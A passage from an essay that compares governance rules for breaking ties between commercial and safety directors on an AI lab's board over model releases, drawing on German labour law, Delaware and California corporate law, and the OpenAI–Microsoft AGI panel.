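The German rule also depends on a quorum of half the seats, which lets the shareholders' members decide even if every employee member is absent. Under Delaware's standard quorum, the five safety directors could block a commercial chair's casting vote by staying away.

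### A neutral chair who waits for a tie

German workplaces also have the conciliation committee, or *Einigungsstelle*, which is closer to the neutral member. Either an employer or its works council can usually call for one when they can't agree on a matter such as shift rosters or a new computer system. Under the Works Constitution Act (English text from Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice), each side appoints the same number of members, and both must agree on an independent chair. If they can't, the labour court appoints one.

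The chair doesn't take part in the first vote. If that vote is tied, the committee resumes its discussion, and the chair joins the next vote. Both sides therefore have to reveal their positions before they know how the chair will vote, and they get another chance to agree.

The two sides usually settle, according to *Die Einigungsstelle* (Grüninger, 2019), a guide for works councils from an advice centre linked to the trade unions. Most chairs are labour judges who do the work privately on the side, and most cases end in a compromise that the chair has mediated. The meetings are long, with many breaks for each side to confer. One of the guide's headings translates as "The aim is agreement, justice is only a means". That attitude is sensible for a dispute over a shift roster, but worrying when the question is whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

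At the lab, the board would tie on Monday and then talk with the chair present. She might suggest three weeks of testing and a launch to a few hundred customers. If neither group changed its position, she would vote on the two original motions, and the result would be the same as with a neutral member.

A neutral chair who votes only after a tie and a neutral member who votes from the start can produce different results when a director is absent. Suppose one safety director is ill and the release motion passes by five votes to four. Because there is no tie, the neutral chair never votes. A neutral member who votes from the start could make it five to five, and the motion would fail. A lab that wants its neutral person to vote only after a tie therefore has to make sure that a release can't pass just because a director is absent.

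How quickly the committee can act depends on whether its chair is already in office. German law allows a standing committee, but Grüninger writes that these are rare, so the two sides normally look for a chair after the dispute has begun. If they need the labour court, it has up to four weeks to deliver its order, and either side then has two weeks to appeal. Up to six weeks can therefore pass before an appeal court looks at the case. At a lab where releases need the board's approval, the safety directors could get all the delay they want by rejecting every proposed chair.

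A 2024 case in Cologne shows what can happen when someone tries to speed up the process. According to Landesarbeitsgericht Köln's *Auch in Eilfällen keine Entscheidungskompetenz der Einigungsstelle vor formeller Rechtskraft* (2024), a sports retailer and its works council disagreed over rosters due to start within days. On Friday 3 May, the labour court appointed a lawyer proposed by the employer to chair the conciliation committee. At 8.46 that evening, he emailed an invitation to a meeting at his office at one o'clock the next day. The works council's lawyer replied that nobody from its side could come and that it would never accept him as chair. The committee met anyway, without the works council's members, and approved the rosters just before eight on Saturday evening.

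The works council appealed that night. On 16 May the higher court held that a committee can't decide anything until its appointment is final, however urgent the matter. It also replaced the chair because of doubts about his impartiality. By then some of the rosters had expired, which ended the dispute over them.

If one side appoints nobody to a conciliation committee, or its members stay away after proper notice, the chair and the members who attend ordinarily decide without them. The process is most vulnerable before the chair's appointment is final, because the side that benefits from delay can dispute it.

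### Three neutral members instead of one

In January 1977 a British government committee under the historian Alan Bullock proposed employee directors for companies with 2,000 or more employees. It recommended a "2x + y" formula, under which shareholders and employees would each have x seats and would jointly choose a smaller third group of y directors, with y an odd number greater than one. The committee's members from industry refused to sign the majority report, and the government retreated to a milder plan in 1978. Parliament never passed either version, so Bullock's formula has no track record.

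A lab could seat five commercial directors, five safety directors and three neutral members. A motion would need seven of the 13 votes. If the commercial and safety directors voted as opposing blocs, two of the three neutral members would decide the outcome.

Three people are harder to intimidate than one, and they can correct each other's mistakes. In the earlier example, using a neutral member who judged 80% of models correctly was better than never releasing a disputed model, as long as a dangerous release did less than about 129 units of harm. If three such people judged independently, their majority would be right 89.6% of the time, and that limit would rise to about 279 units.

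The lab could also require eight votes for a release, so the five commercial directors would need all three neutral members. Together, the three would approve only 51% of the safe models but less than 1% of the dangerous ones, and the break-even point would be above 2,000 units. One extra vote would therefore add a lot of protection, though a commercial director would object that the lab would shelve nearly half of its safe but disputed models. All these figures are too favourable, because the three would not judge independently.

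If there are three neutral seats, the two groups may divide them up. The commercial directors might get a banker and the safety directors a campaigner, leaving only the third person neutral. The board would then have six votes on each side and one neutral member, which is close to the German coal and steel arrangement, where each side has an additional member of its own. Requiring every candidate to win a majority of both groups doesn't prevent this, because the groups can trade their approval.

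If one of the three neutral seats is empty, the other two neutral directors can still settle the dispute if they agree. If they disagree, the vote is tied six to six and the default outcome applies. Three neutral seats therefore handle a single absence better than one does, but the groups have to find three people they all accept, and finding even one is hard in this field.

### A tiebreaker appointed by a court

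California law provides for a director similar to the German neutral member. Under section 308 of the state's Corporations Code, a court may appoint a provisional director when a board with an even number of directors is equally divided and the deadlock is harming or endangering the business. The provisional director must be impartial and cannot be a shareholder, a creditor or a close relative of another director. They have the same powers as any other director until the deadlock ends. Any director can ask the court for one, so a safety director could do this without shareholder support.

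However, the rule applies to California corporations. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, but both are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware has provisional directors too, but only for "close corporations", which have few stockholders and don't sell shares to the public. A larger Delaware company normally has to ask for a custodian, and the conditions for getting one are hard to meet in a dispute over one model.

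The best-known Delaware case involved TransPerfect, a profitable translation company whose two founders were its only directors and could hardly agree on anything. One of them went to court in 2014. In August 2015 the Court of Chancery appointed a custodian to sell the company and let him vote as a third director on important matters that divided the founders. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sale in 2017.

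Going to court is far too slow for the lab, because the safety directors' six weeks would be over long before a trial. The default outcome would apply until the court acted, so asking the court would help whichever group the default already favoured. The remedy is also dangerous to both groups, because asking for help with a tie could lead to a sale of the company. It is useful mainly when a board has stopped functioning altogether.

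Even a California provisional director would not be very secure, because a majority of the shareholders can remove one at any time. The commercial directors could get rid of an unwelcome tiebreaker if the shareholders agreed with them.

### Experts who settle only the facts

Some ties come from a disagreement about facts, and outsiders may be able to settle those facts without taking over the whole decision. OpenAI and Microsoft tried this kind of arrangement for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were set to end when OpenAI reached AGI, so the two companies needed a way to tell when that had happened.

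*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the two companies tried to settle what would count as AGI. A 2023 agreement reportedly tied AGI to systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. That is easier to measure than the charter's definition, but it is a financial test. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

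Under the terms Microsoft (2025) published, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the expert panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so OpenAI controlled when the question arose. The announcement didn't specify who would choose the experts or how long they would have to decide.

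The panel appears to have lasted only six months. In February 2026 the companies said the process for determining AGI was unchanged. But the amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April fixes the revenue payments through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and the announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison concluded that the clause was dead "as far as I can tell". A remnant may survive for the research methods, which the April announcement doesn't cover. I found no public sign that the panel ever had a declaration to verify, so it offers no evidence on how well experts do this job. It does show that two parties can easily drop an outside panel when both would prefer a fixed date.

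A lab's panel would need a narrower question than whether to release the model. For example, it could estimate the chance that the model causes serious harm through misuse. Suppose the commercial directors would all accept a risk of up to 2%, and the safety directors up to 0.3%. They disagree on Monday because they estimate the risk differently.

| The panel's estimate | Commercial directors | Safety directors | Result |
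|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | Release | The model goes out |
| 1% | Release | Hold | The board still ties |
| 5% | Hold | Hold | The lab keeps testing |

A panel can therefore settle the dispute only if the directors accept its estimate and that estimate falls outside the range where the two groups' values lead them to different decisions. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care. The directors could also promise in advance to accept the finding, but they would still have to exercise their own judgement.

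The board could close the gap in the middle by setting a single limit, say 0.7%, before anyone knows which model it will apply to. The two groups would then argue over values months earlier, when no customers were waiting. That argument would also be harder, because both groups would know they were settling many releases at once.

Which side the panel favours depends on who may consult it and what happens to the release while it works. If releases need approval and only the safety directors can refer questions to the panel, they can use a referral to delay a release. A standing panel with its own access to the model might answer within a week or two. Finding experts after the tie could take most of the six weeks, and either group of directors could prolong the search by objecting to candidates.

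### A veto with a time limit

The safety directors in the invented dispute want only a six-week delay, so the simplest remedy may be to let them have it. Since 1949, Britain's House of Lords has similarly been able to delay most bills from the House of Commons for about a year, but not to stop them permanently. The German rule for appointing managers also lets a minority block a decision for a limited time. On a board of 20, seven members can deny a candidate the two-thirds majority needed at first, but after the committee's month is up, a simple majority is enough.

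A lab could write this as a voting rule. For the first six weeks after managers propose a release, it would need eight votes out of ten, so any three directors could delay it. After that, the lab would release the model unless a majority voted to stop it.

Under this rule the safety directors would win on Monday without a neutral member. The commercial directors would know the date after which only a majority could hold up the release, and could plan their contracts around it. But the safety directors would have little reason not to veto every model, unless the lab limited them to, say, two vetoes a year.

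The bigger problem is that if testing finds something alarming in week five but no commercial director is persuaded, the model is still released in week seven. In the earlier example, where a dangerous release loses 50 units and waiting destroys a tenth of a safe release's value, releasing every disputed model after six weeks would be worth −0.63 units per model. If a neutral member instead decided when the veto expired, and the tests had raised that member's accuracy to 95%, the value would be 0.75 units per model. A time limit is therefore useful when the delay is likely to change minds, or when someone decides at the end whether to release the model, instead of the release being automatic.

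A neutral person could have the power to lift the veto early, which can only help the commercial directors. Or she could have the power to renew a veto that would otherwise lapse after six weeks, which can only help the safety directors. In both cases she would decide whether the lab is likely to learn enough from more testing to justify the wait, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. She would also see a record of what the lab had learned in the previous weeks.

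If the seat is empty, a veto that lasts until someone lifts it keeps the model unreleased, while a veto that lapses unless someone renews it lets the release go ahead. A lab could probably accept a veto that lapses for models it hosts, since it can withdraw them later. Before publishing a model's weights, it would do better to keep the veto in place until someone lifts it. Safety vetoes have a precedent in OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can already delay releases, and a lab would be adding a time limit and a neutral decision-maker.

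### The rules compared

The table shows how each rule would handle the six-week dispute if releases need the board's approval, except where the rule itself changes that.

| Rule | Who decides | How soon | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral member | The neutral member | At Monday's meeting | Commercial directors, who otherwise lack a sixth vote |
| Casting vote | The chair | At Monday's meeting | The chair's side |
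| Neutral chair who waits for a tie | The chair, if talks fail | Within days if in office; six weeks or more if a court must appoint her | Safety directors until she is in office, then commercial directors |
| Three neutral members | Any two of them | At Monday's meeting | Commercial directors, but less so if a release needs all three |
| Court appointment | A judge, then the appointee | Months or years, if at all | Safety directors, because nothing happens meanwhile |
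| Panel on facts | The experts, unless their estimate falls between the groups' limits | One or two weeks if the panel exists | Safety directors, if the estimate settles nothing |
| Veto that lapses | Any three directors, then the calendar | Six weeks | Safety directors at first, commercial directors afterwards |
| Veto that a neutral person may lift | That person | Between a day and six weeks | Safety directors until she acts |

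A lab can also combine these rules. For instance, a panel could estimate the model's risk during a six-week veto, and a neutral member could then use the estimate to decide on the release. This would take longer than a casting vote, but the lab would spend the time learning about the model instead of looking for someone to break the tie.

### Terms for a lab that wants a neutral member

If a lab chose a neutral member anyway, most of the difficulties would be in the details of her appointment. The draft terms below are for a Delaware company with five commercial directors, five safety directors and one neutral member.

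| Subject | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Scope | She votes on every motion to train or release a model, and can propose such motions herself. Publishing weights needs a majority of each group instead. |
| Default outcome | A new model stays unreleased until the board approves it. A training run continues, but any three directors can pause it for 72 hours so that the board can meet. |
| Appointment deadline | The two groups choose her successor six months before her term ends. If they miss the date, an outside body named in the charter chooses within 30 days. |
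| Substitute | The groups choose a substitute at the same time and in the same way. The substitute gets the same papers and votes only when the neutral member can't. |
| Information | She sees all test results, hires her own technical staff, and can speak to the testing teams without a manager present. |
| Term | She serves four years and can't be reappointed. Her successor attends meetings for the last three months. |
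| Pay | She gets a fixed fee in cash and no shares. The lab can't change the fee during her term. |
| Removal | Only serious misconduct or incapacity counts. Three directors can start the process, and an outside arbitrator decides whether they have a case. |

The neutral member's remit is narrow because both groups are more likely to accept someone who can't also decide their pay or the budget. But there will be arguments over what counts as a release. German law deals with a similar problem in two stages. A labour court refuses to set up a conciliation committee only if the committee obviously has no authority over the matter. Once the committee has decided, the losing side has two weeks to challenge the decision for exceeding the committee's powers. A lab could likewise let the neutral member vote unless the question was plainly outside her remit, and have an arbitrator check doubtful cases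 afterwards. If the vote was on a launch, the arbitrator would have to check it before the model was released.

The outside body that fills the seat after a missed deadline should have no stake in the lab. Otherwise one group may have a reason to hold out, as shareholders do under the German coal and steel act. If both groups expect the body to choose someone about midway between them, neither gains much by refusing a similar candidate earlier. But if they expect it to pick someone friendly to industry, the safety directors will have to accept such a person from the start. Labour courts can choose the chairs of conciliation committees because a statute gives them that job. A lab can't use its charter to make a court do the same, so it would need an arbitration institution that had agreed beforehand to make the choice.

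The term on information copies an idea from the Works Constitution Act. A German works council can call on experts when it needs them, but the employer may dispute the need. If the council has to assess the use of artificial intelligence, the act deems an expert necessary. A lab should likewise accept in advance that its neutral member needs an expert, so that managers can't cause delays by arguing that the test reports are clear enough for a layperson.

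Her fee needs protection because the company pays it. In a conciliation committee, the employer pays the independent chair and any outside members, and the act lets a ministry cap their fees according to the time required, the complexity of the dispute and their lost earnings. A lab has no ministry to cap fees, but it can set the fee before anyone knows whom the groups will choose.

The removal term is the hardest to write in Delaware, where stockholders can usually dismiss a director regardless of an arbitrator's opinion. The lab would probably have to create a separate share that elects the neutral member, much as Anthropic's Class T share elects the trust's directors, and give it to a holder who promised to follow the groups' joint choice and the arbitrator's finding.

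### How a boycott or an empty seat could defeat the terms

If the five commercial directors boycott a meeting, the five safety directors and the neutral member still make up Delaware's standard quorum of six. The safety directors can then pass a motion even if the neutral member votes against it. Boycotting a meeting that the neutral member attends is therefore a bad mistake, because it gives the other group more power than it would have in a full meeting.

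If the neutral director's seat is empty, either group can stop all business by boycotting, because the quorum is still six and a boycott leaves only five directors. Under the draft terms, a tie also blocks a release, so the safety directors would be the ones with a reason to delay the appointment.

The deadline limits this, and so does Delaware's usual rule that a director stays in office until a successor is elected. But neither helps if the neutral member dies or resigns, so she needs a substitute. Delaware directors can't send someone else to vote in their place, so the substitute would have to be a twelfth director whom the charter allows to vote only when the neutral member can't. The charter would also have to leave the substitute out of the quorum count while the neutral member is able to serve. Otherwise, a substitute appointed to guard against boycotts would make them easier by raising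 the quorum from six directors to seven.

Lowering the quorum is an easier precaution. Delaware law allows a quorum as low as one third, which is four directors out of eleven, so either group could meet and vote alone, and neither could block a decision by staying away. But one group could also call a meeting at such short notice that the other couldn't attend. The chair in the Cologne case gave the works council less than a day's notice, on a weekend, and approved the rosters without it. A lab with a low quorum would need a minimum notice period, perhaps 72 hours, and a rule that the board can't vote on a release that wasn't on the agenda.

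ADVANT Beiten recommends that German companies agree in advance on how to remove a board member who boycotts meetings, possibly by letting the opposing shareholders do it for good cause. At a lab, either group could abuse this power. For example, the other group could vote out a safety director who missed two meetings through illness. It would be safer to let the arbitrator decide whether the absences were a boycott, and to let the group that lost the director choose the replacement.

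A group could also challenge the neutral member's appointment. Suppose the neutral member and her substitute both resign after a bitter vote, and the outside body names a successor within 30 days. The safety directors go to court, claiming that he once advised one of the lab's investors. If he can't vote until the case is over, as the Cologne court's rule would require, they gain months of delay even if they lose. If he can vote at once and is biased, he might approve a release before anyone removes him. Until the court rules, the lab could let him vote only on reversible steps, such as a hosted launch to a limited number of customers, and leave everything else to the default outcome.
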